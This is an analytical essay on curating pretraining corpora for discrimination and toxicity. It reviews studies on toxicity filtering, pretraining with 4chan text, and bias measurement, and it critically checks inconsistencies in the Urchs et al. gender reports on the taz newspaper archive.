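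The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the software was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer web pages. But the gap is large, and the list contains words that are slurs when outsiders use them but friendly among insiders, so better software would probably still find a gap. After the deletion, 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in African American English.

A trained classifier is less crude than a list of banned words, but it can also remove one group more than another. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares strategies for removing harmful text from pretraining corpora and reports that both word rules and classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The curator of the newspaper archive would have the same problem even with perfect labels, because women appear more often in the articles that stereotype them.

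### Producing and recognising toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how such filters affect a model. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the training text at a time. They filtered C4 for toxicity with Perspective, a widely used classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. Its makers recommend a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. A threshold of 0.3 would delete 39% of C4, while 0.9 would delete 5%.

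Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after finetuning on examples of toxic and harmless text. The models that recognised it best had learned from a corpus with the *least* toxic 8% of pages removed. At the strictest filtering threshold, scores on general question-answering tests also fell by an average of 2.7%, though this may be because the model had less text to learn from.

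The results fit the newspaper archive, where the developers of the writing assistant and the sexism detector could apply the same classifier to the same articles, accept all its labels, and still want to delete articles from opposite ends of the scale. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the model's intended behaviour should determine the filter.

Even the developer of the writing assistant may not want toxic text removed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They increased the amount of 4chan text from one version to the next, up to 25% of the mix. Every version had the same amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, so a reduction in clean text couldn't explain any difference between them.

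They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was to ask the model to be respectful. Two were forms of finetuning, on good examples or on people's preferences between answers. The last was steering, which shifts the numbers inside the model away from a direction associated with toxicity each time it writes a word. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, from 0 to 100:

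| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Finetuning on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model before correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the most useful comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the C4 model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was slightly less toxic, at 16.3 against 19.8, and lost much less of its general ability. Beyond 10%, adding more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

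Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little toxic text stores the concept of toxicity mixed up with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs unrelated abilities. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan posts than from those of one trained without them.

These models were small, and one trained on trillions of tokens might learn the concept of abuse from what remains after filtering. The stereotypes in a 1950s newspaper are also much subtler than 4chan posts, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends beyond toxicity. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that pretraining data should exclude any text a model shouldn't imitate. Whether the 4chan posts were a defect depended on what the developer did after pretraining, and a curator may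 know even less about that than about the model's final use.

### Curators who can't wait

People who want to judge a corpus in advance can reasonably reply that companies pretrain general-purpose models before anyone knows everything their customers will do with them. Talat and Blodgett point out that people keep finding uses for these models that their developers never imagined, from tutoring to planning holidays, and that what counts as fair may differ for each. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every new use, so the curator has to decide now whether to keep or delete each article, and a curator who refuses to judge in effect keeps them all.

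Talat, Névéol and colleagues (2022) support both sides in *You Reap What You Sow*. They argue that bias depends on context, so researchers should develop measures for particular tasks instead of looking for one that works everywhere. But they also warn that correcting a model only after training leaves harmful residues, and they want developers to consider fairness from the start.

The reply shows that curators have to make decisions without knowing the use. It doesn't show that they can do so without guessing at it. Suppose a curator expects 90% of the models trained on the archive to be writing assistants and 10% to be sexism detectors. Deleting the stereotyped articles makes an assistant slightly better, which the curator counts as a gain of 1, and a detector much worse, which counts as a loss of 6. The average effect is

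0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.3

so the curator should delete the articles. If 20% of the models are detectors, the average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, and the curator should keep them. The articles are the same in both cases. The curator's decision may be sensible, but it is a bet on future uses, and someone who expects other uses has no reason to accept it as a verdict on the archive.

The curator can also make the decision easier to reverse. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the banned-word filter applied, so later developers can choose. For the newspaper archive, the curator could mark the stereotyped articles and leave them in. This doesn't help the company that has to pretrain a model next month, but it knows more about its plans than the library does.

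### Judging old text by current norms

In 2024, Urchs and colleagues proposed a way to choose a standard without knowing exactly how people would use a model. Because training removes a text's context, they wanted developers to judge the text as if an outsider had written it today.

The argument works best for the writing assistant. If the assistant introduces a chemist as a "pretty mother of two", her colleagues won't excuse the phrase just because it dates from 1955. The argument doesn't apply to the historian, who isn't training a model. For the sexism detector, it is a good reason to label the old articles by current norms, but not to delete them. The lost context can help a curator label an article, but it doesn't settle how the article should be used.

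Training may not remove all the context, either. A newspaper article often contains clues to its age, such as names, prices and turns of phrase. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. The models did best on tests from around the same time as their text, and the newest model did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama years. Finetuning on text from the tests' period didn't remove the difference. This shows that the age of the text affects what a model learns, but not that the model can recognise a stereotype as old-fashioned.

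Developers can also add context to the text itself. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that adds a toxicity score to each training text and later asks the model to write something with a score of zero. Compared with ordinary training on clean text, this cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on another. A curator could begin each article in the archive with its date and the newspaper's name. The developer would have to check whether this worked for stereotypes, since the results for toxicity were mixed.

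The more serious difficulty is that an outside reader may mistake Black speakers' friendly use of a reclaimed slur for an insult and delete those texts, much as the list of banned words did. The model would then learn less from Black writers and probably work less well for Black users. Urchs and colleagues had good reason to worry that a model might repeat the word in the wrong setting, but their rule could exclude writing by some of the people it is meant to protect.

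### Texts that nearly every user would reject

Some texts are bad enough that a curator can remove them without knowing how the corpus will be used. *Dolma* excludes documents in which the same token or sequence of tokens repeats more than a hundred times. It also excludes pages with six or more email addresses, phone numbers or similar personal details, which made up about 0.1% of the data, and masks such details in other pages. A writing assistant might repeat someone's phone number to a stranger, and neither a sexism detector nor a hiring tool needs phone numbers. A historian might want an old page of addresses, but a library could let her consult it under supervision.

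Users reject these texts because they are useless or invade people's privacy, and neither reason has much to do with discrimination. Crude abuse of women is a better test. The developer of the hiring tool would probably not want it, but the historian and the developer of the sexism detector would. Even the developer of the writing assistant might keep some, judging by the results with 4chan posts.

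All four would still call such a page sexist, so the curator can label it before anyone requests the archive and let each user decide whether to keep it.

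## Whether a detector can be tested, and a report be neutral, without agreed answers

People will agree when a curator labels a page of crude abuse as sexist, but most of a newspaper archive is less clear-cut, so a developer has no gold standard for scoring software that screens it. Urchs and colleagues list among their limitations that the lack of comparable studies and benchmarks makes their software hard to evaluate. But a discrimination report consists of counts, and a developer can test whether the software counts correctly by running it on texts with known counts, before anyone decides what the counts ought to be.

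### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take the tools for such tests from the social sciences. They separate a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the observable quantities used to measure it. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one common measure of it. Unequal treatment in a newspaper is also a construct, and women's share of direct quotes is one possible measure.

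A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. No single test establishes validity, so researchers check whether the measure seems sensible to people who know the subject, agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and predicts what it should. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies similar ideas from psychological testing to measures of bias in language software. One such idea is that two versions of a test should give the same person similar scores.

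### Names, pronouns and quotations

Two careful readers will nearly always agree on who "she" is in a newspaper article. A developer can therefore mark the people, pronouns and quotations in a sample of articles by hand and compare the software's output with those marks, as Torabi Asr and colleagues did for the Canadian news. Urchs and colleagues report no such test of their German software, although they acknowledge that current programs link German pronouns to people less accurately.

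Urchs and colleagues could have tested their pronoun-linking program on TüBa-D/Z, a hand-labelled collection of 1.8 million tokens whose articles come from the *taz* itself. *Efficient and Effective Coreference Resolution for German* (Petersen-Frey, Hatzel and Biemann, 2025) reports such a test of a different, new program. It scored 81.8 on a combined F1 measure, where 100 is perfect, compared with 78.8 for the researchers' previous program. These scores don't apply to the reports by Urchs and colleagues, because they used another program. Even this gold standard has faults. Petersen-Frey and colleagues found that many of the errors on news articles involved references that the annotators had failed to mark.

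A single accuracy score wouldn't be enough for a report on gender, because the software may make more errors with one gender than the other. The Canadian software was about 16% less likely to detect a quoted woman than a quoted man. If the *taz* software had the same gap, a year with 89 women for every 100 men would appear in the report as having about 75 women for every 100 men.

In her thesis, Urchs lists some known faults in the software. It groups everyone with the same name into one actor, and when a surname appears alone, it assigns the mention to someone with that surname. In an article about Bill and Hillary Clinton, it could assign "Clinton" to the wrong person. Urchs also found that many words had no entry in the software's table of word meanings, probably because they were rare or inflected.

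Reading some of the results can also reveal errors. *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, the follow-up study that filters the corpus, gives a profile of the East German politician Peter-Michael Diestel as an example of unequal quotation. The study reports that the men in the article speak in their own words and the female actors, "Eppelmann, Heitmann" and others, do not. These are presumably Rainer Eppelmann and Steffen Heitmann, two male politicians. The software or the researchers could have made the mistake, but a reader who knows German politics can spot it without a theory of discrimination.

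### Swapping women and men

A developer can also introduce a bias of known size and check whether the software detects it. One such test swaps the genders in a set of articles, so that every "she" becomes "he" and every "Anna" becomes "Karl". If the software treats both genders alike, the ratio of women to men it reports should invert, from 75 women per 100 men (0.75) to 100 women per 75 men (1.33).

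Suppose the ratio after the swap is only 1.20. Let t be the true ratio of women to men in the original articles, and k the software's chance of finding a woman divided by its chance of finding a man. Then

original result = k × t = 0.75

result after the swap = k / t = 1.20

Multiplying the two ratios gives k² = 0.90, so k is about 0.95. Dividing them gives t² = 0.625, so t is about 0.79. The software finds women about 5% less often than men, and the corrected ratio is 0.79 instead of 0.75. The calculation needs no labelled texts, but it assumes that the swap changes nothing else. This is harder to ensure in German, where grammatical articles and many job titles also change with gender.

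Tone needs a similar test. A developer could take neutral sentences, insert the same insult into some of those about women, and check that the score for women falls while the score for men does not change. Urchs and colleagues report neither kind of test.

### Prediction of an outside outcome

If a developer claims that a marker reveals a risk of harm, the marker should predict that harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared scores from word embeddings with the behaviour of finished programs, and the scores often failed this test. A developer could test the markers in a discrimination report by training the same small model on versions of a corpus with different shares of women and checking how each model treats women. Nobody has yet done this with the *taz* reports.

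Historians need a different outside check because they don't plan to train anything. Public records give the gender of every member of the German parliament, so a researcher could check whether the software classifies them correctly and whether women's share of the politicians in the corpus tracks their share of seats. Urchs and colleagues found more coverage of women from the 2010s onward, roughly as one would expect. But this is weak evidence that the software is accurate, because software that missed a fifth of all women in every year would show the same trend.

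### Testing a judge when two labels are defensible

Some developers still want verdicts, and many now get them from language models, which they usually test against a single human label for each text. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this test can lead developers to pick the wrong model when the instructions allow more than one answer. An annotator who finds both labels reasonable still has to choose one, and people and models may tend to choose differently. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking annotators for every label they consider reasonable.

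Suppose 70 of 100 articles have only one reasonable label. The annotators accept either label for the other 30, but when they must choose, they call 24 "not discriminatory" and 6 "discriminatory".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 clear articles | 65 | 55 |
| Label for the 30 open articles | always "discriminatory" | always "not discriminatory" |
| Score if annotators must choose | 65 + 6 = 71 | 55 + 24 = 79 |
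| Score if either label counts | 65 + 30 = 95 | 55 + 30 = 85 |

Model B scores higher on the usual test, although model A gets more of the clear articles right. In experiments on 11 real rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual test could select a model up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

The method helps when individual annotators accept more than one label. It helps less when annotators split into two groups that each accept only one, different label, because the developer then has to decide whose answers count.

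### Two reports on the same year

Urchs and colleagues have published two reports on the *taz* articles of 2023, one with the corpus and one with the follow-up study. Nobody planned this as a test of reliability, but it works as one:

| | Report published with the corpus | Report in the follow-up study |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with a classified actor | about 10,280 | 10,019 |
| Women | 8,073 | 6,892 |
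| Men | 9,088 | 9,194 |
| **Women per man** | **0.89** | **0.75** |
| Mentions of women | 49,626 | 35,595 |
| Mentions of men | 60,008 | 56,044 |
| **Mentions of women per mention of men** | **0.83** | **0.64** |
| Average tone, women and men | −0.03 and −0.02 | −0.01 and −0.01 |
| Articles using the generic masculine | 31% | 81% |
| Stereotypically feminine words per article | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Stereotypically masculine words per article | 0.11 | 0.76 |

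The newspaper didn't change between the reports, but the number of women fell by 15% and the mentions of women by 28%. The number of men rose by 1%, and the mentions of men fell by 7%. The small gap in tone disappeared, at least to two decimal places.

The follow-up study covers about 260 fewer articles, too few to account for the missing women. Those articles would have had to contain 1,181 women, or between four and five each, when the average article contained fewer than one. The study's filtering, described below, can't explain the difference either, because it removed articles about men, which would have raised women's share.

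So the newer software must have counted differently within the same articles. The two papers describe several new markers but no change in how the software finds people or infers their gender. One guess is that the software's handling of the German pronoun *sie*, which can mean "she" or "they", changed. That would affect counts of women much more than counts of men, and could have removed false mentions of women or lost real ones. The researchers have published the code for both studies, so someone could run both versions on a few hundred hand-labelled articles to see which matches the labels better.

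A user can't yet tell which report to trust, and the choice affects the result. In the follow-up study, the researchers accept a corpus as balanced if the ratio of women to men is between 0.75 and 1.25, both for actors and for mentions. They apply this range to the whole corpus, not to each year. If a user applied it to 2023, the year would pass on both ratios in the report published with the corpus and fail on both in the follow-up. The unrounded ratio for actors in the follow-up is 0.7496, and four more women would have brought it into the range.

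The report in the follow-up study could also mislead a user about its coverage. It lists 10,019 as both the total number of texts and the number of texts with actors. Urchs explains in the guide to the markers at the end of her thesis that a high share of texts with actors indicates full coverage. A user who followed the guide would conclude that the software had covered everything, although it had classified people in only 38% of the year's 26,357 articles.

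### Number of people or treatment of people

The follow-up study added markers for how writers treat the people they mention. The software checks whether a person is the grammatical subject of a sentence, who usually acts, or the object, who is acted on. It also checks whether a person is quoted directly or paraphrased, and counts how often writers use a person's name instead of a pronoun.

The 2023 report shows women with 38.1% of the subject roles, 38.0% of the direct quotes and 38.5% of the mentions by name. These look like three more signs of unequal treatment. But women received 38.8% of all mentions, so they would have had about 39% of everything even if writers had treated each mention of a woman exactly like a mention of a man. A fairer comparison looks at each gender separately:

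| In 2023 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Subject roles as a share of subject and object roles | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Direct quotes as a share of all quotes | 72.0% | 71.5% |
| Names as a share of all mentions | 63.3% | 64.3% |

By these figures, which follow from the report's own totals, the *taz* treated the women and men it mentioned almost identically, but it mentioned more men, and each man more often. The three markers therefore add little independent evidence. Jacobs and Wallach raise this problem when they ask whether a measure can be told apart from measures of something else. A reader who took the three percentages as independent findings would overestimate the evidence of discrimination in 2023. The result covers only that year, and earlier decades may differ.

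### How the filter works

The software in the follow-up study removes articles as well as describing them. For each article, it calculates three ratios for women and the same three for men:

subject ratio = (times a subject + 1) / (times an object + 1)

quotation ratio = (direct quotes + 1) / (indirect quotes + 1)

naming ratio = (mentions by name + 1) / (mentions by pronoun + 1)

Adding 1 to each count, known as Laplace smoothing, avoids dividing by zero. If women's and men's ratios differ by more than 0.5, the article gets a flag. A fourth flag marks a difference of more than 0.3 in average tone. The user can change these thresholds and decide how many flags lead to removal; the researchers chose two.

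Because of the smoothing, the detector can flag an article about only one gender. Suppose an article has one man, who is the subject of one sentence, and no women. His subject ratio is (1 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 2. The women's ratio is (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1, even though the article has no women. The difference is 1, twice the threshold, so the detector flags the article.

The software can flag articles that mention both genders almost as easily. In 2023, people were subjects about 18 times as often as they were objects, so many articles have no people as objects. The subject ratio is then the number of subjects plus one. If women are the subject of five sentences and men of six, the ratios are 6 and 7, and the software flags the article. An early version of *Fair Play in the Newsroom* describes the thresholds as picking out articles in which one gender is at least twice as prominent as the other,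 but in this example men are the subject of only a fifth more sentences than women.

A detector can flag even proportional treatment. If women are subjects 12 times and objects 4 times, and men are subjects 3 times and objects once, both are subjects three quarters of the time. But the smoothed subject-to-object ratios are 2.6 for women and 2.0 for men, a difference of 0.6.

The software would also flag the two-sentence example about Anna Weber's budget. Weber is the subject three times ("Anna Weber presented", "Weber said", "she would resign") and never an object, so her ratio is 4. Karl Brandt is also a subject, but the software leaves him out and gives men a ratio of 1.

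The filter also does not account for which gender is treated worse. One of the researchers' examples of a naming gap is a review of a film about a young woman called Deniz. The reviewer keeps using her name but soon refers to the men by pronouns. Urchs treats frequent naming as a sign that a writer sees someone as an individual, so by this marker the review favours the woman. The software would still flag it, which is reasonable if the aim is equal treatment. But a user who wanted to remove discrimination against women would lose some articles that treat them well.

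### A range that favours men

After removing flagged articles, the software balances the whole corpus. It repeatedly removes the articles that contribute most to the remaining imbalance, until the ratios of women to men are between 0.75 and 1.25.

The researchers describe this range as symmetrical, with neither gender more than 25% ahead. At the top of the range, there are 125 women for every 100 men, so women are ahead by a quarter. But at the bottom, there are 75 women for every 100 men, so men are ahead by a third. A range that treated both genders alike would run from 0.80 to 1.25 women per man.

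The difference is small, but it shows how arithmetic that nobody meant as a value judgement can build a standard into the software. It also affects corpora near the boundary, since one with 78 women per 100 men would pass, but if the genders were swapped, the ratio would be 1.28 and the corpus would fail.

### Removing 279,772 articles or 20

In her thesis, Urchs reprints an early version of the follow-up study. It agrees with the current version on almost everything except the number of articles that the flags removed:

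| | Version in the thesis | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Flags needed for removal | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Thresholds | 0.3 for tone, 0.5 for the rest | the same |
| Women and men in the 2023 report | 6,892 and 9,194 | the same |
| **Articles removed because of flags** | **279,772** | **20** |
| Articles removed in balancing | 17,815 | 17,816 |
| Gap in subject roles, before and after | about 30 and 5 points | the same |

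The current version adds the formulas, some examples and a breakdown of the flags, but not the reason the number fell from 279,772 to 20. The 2023 reports are identical, which suggests the researchers didn't change how the software counts people. The stated rule for removal didn't change either.

The balancing step stops once the ratios are in range, so the number of articles it removes should depend heavily on what the flags have already removed. Yet it removed 17,815 articles when the flags were supposed to have removed 279,772, and 17,816 when they were supposed to have removed 20. Such similar counts are unlikely to be a coincidence. More likely, the balancing started from nearly the same collection both times, with the 279,772 articles still in it.

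The researchers found only 20 articles with more than one flag, which is also hard to believe under the published formulas. The current version describes 17,796 of the removed articles, which together contained 35,995 men, 190,192 mentions of men and no women. The average article therefore had two men and about eleven mentions of them. In the proportions of the 2023 report, those eleven mentions would include about seven by name and four by pronoun, with six in subject roles and none in object roles. The men's naming ratio would be 8 / 5 = 1.6 and their subject ratio 7, while both ratios would be 1 for the absent women, so an ordinary article of this kind would get two flags. The software probably applied a different rule from the one in the paper.

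Whatever the flags did, the later removals should at least be able to produce the result that the researchers report, a corpus close to parity. The figures for 2004 allow a check. The software found 7,523 women and 16,057 men in that year, a ratio of 0.47. To reach even the bottom of the accepted range by removing only men, it would have to bring the number of men down to about 10,030:

men to remove = 16,057 − 7,523 / 0.75 ≈ 6,027

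At two men per article, this means removing about 3,000 articles from 2004 alone. The researchers report removing around 400 to 500 a year from the mid-1990s, and just over 650 in the peak year. Removing 500 from 2004 would take out about 1,000 men and raise the ratio from 0.47 to 0.50.

The range applies to the corpus as a whole, so other years could in theory make up for 2004. But six years like 2004 would require removing 36,162 men, more than the software removed from all 45 years. Urchs and colleagues had earlier found that men clearly outnumbered women from the 1990s onwards, with a shift only from the 2010s. Even recent years don't help much. In 2023, the software removed fewer than 300 articles, with perhaps 3,200 mentions of men, which would leave the ratio of mentions at about 0.67.

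So the removals in the current version almost certainly can't produce the reported balance. Removing 279,772 articles might have done so, and the results may date from the early version. The software never classified more than 23,580 people in a year, or about 1.06 million over 45 years, so at most 1.06 million articles can contain a classified person. Removing 279,772 articles would have deleted more than a quarter of those. *Fair Play in the Newsroom* also states that the software found women or men in 1,834,018 articles, practically the entire corpus. The same calculation rules out that figure.

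These are errors in reporting, or perhaps in the code, and they don't refute the idea of a discrimination report. Anyone who wants to use the balanced corpus should first run the counting software on it to check whether the ratios are in range, which people can do without agreeing about discrimination.

### Whether the report is neutral

A discrimination report is neutral in the sense that it contains no verdict. But Urchs had to choose what to count, and in her guide to the markers she takes positions, which may be right, on what the results mean. For example, she describes the generic masculine as a source of exclusion and a negative gap in tone as a sign of systematic bias against women.

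Some of the guidance would also mislead users. According to the guide, a difference in tone as small as 0.02 is meaningful, but the average tone for women changed by that much between the two reports on 2023, so a change of software alone can produce such a difference. The guide also says that a high proportion of women in object roles is a sign that writers show them as passive. For the percentage version of the same marker, it says a lower figure for women means the same thing. One of the two is presumably a mistake, but a user who followed both would conclude that women were at a disadvantage whatever the number was.

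A developer has to choose markers, but the guide would be more neutral if it stated what each marker counts and kept the interpretation separate. The interpretation would preferably come with the comparison it assumes. For instance, women's low share of subject roles means little until the user compares it with their share of the mentions.

### False assurance, misuse and indecision

Urchs worries that somebody could use a good report to present a dataset as "clean" or "neutral" when it has problems the software doesn't detect. For example, the software doesn't detect irony, the choice of topics or people without a pronoun. She also fears that organisations will treat the report as a formality. She says researchers can't prevent such uses but should acknowledge them.

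To guard against false assurance, a developer could state on the report's first line that it covers 10,019 of 26,357 articles, list what the software can't detect, and give its error rates for women and men. The risk of false assurance also isn't an argument for giving verdicts, because a company that wanted to mislead people would find the label "not discriminatory" much more useful than a page of figures.

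Users could also skew a corpus deliberately. Setting the accepted range to 0 to 0.1 instead of 0.75 to 1.25, for example, would make the software remove most of the women. Urchs and colleagues discourage such uses. The added danger is probably modest, because anyone who wanted to exclude women from a corpus could do it with a list of first names. The software logs every article it removes, and publishing the log would let others check the selection, but a curator acting in bad faith wouldn't publish it.

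Indecision seems the most likely outcome in practice. A developer with a deadline and a table of thirty figures may do nothing, or may accept the software's suggested settings. Urchs calls the balanced corpus only a suggestion and points out that users can change every threshold. But a user who changes nothing applies the researchers' standard of two flags and a range of 0.75 to 1.25. The early version even describes the flag count as the number needed to classify a text as discriminatory, which is a verdict. In the ethics section of *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, the researchers accept that filtering involves normative decisions about which content counts as discriminatory.

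The software could leave more of the decision to users by having no default range and prompting them for a range and a reason before it shows any results. This would make it harder for them to adopt a standard without noticing, or to pick one that the corpus already meets.
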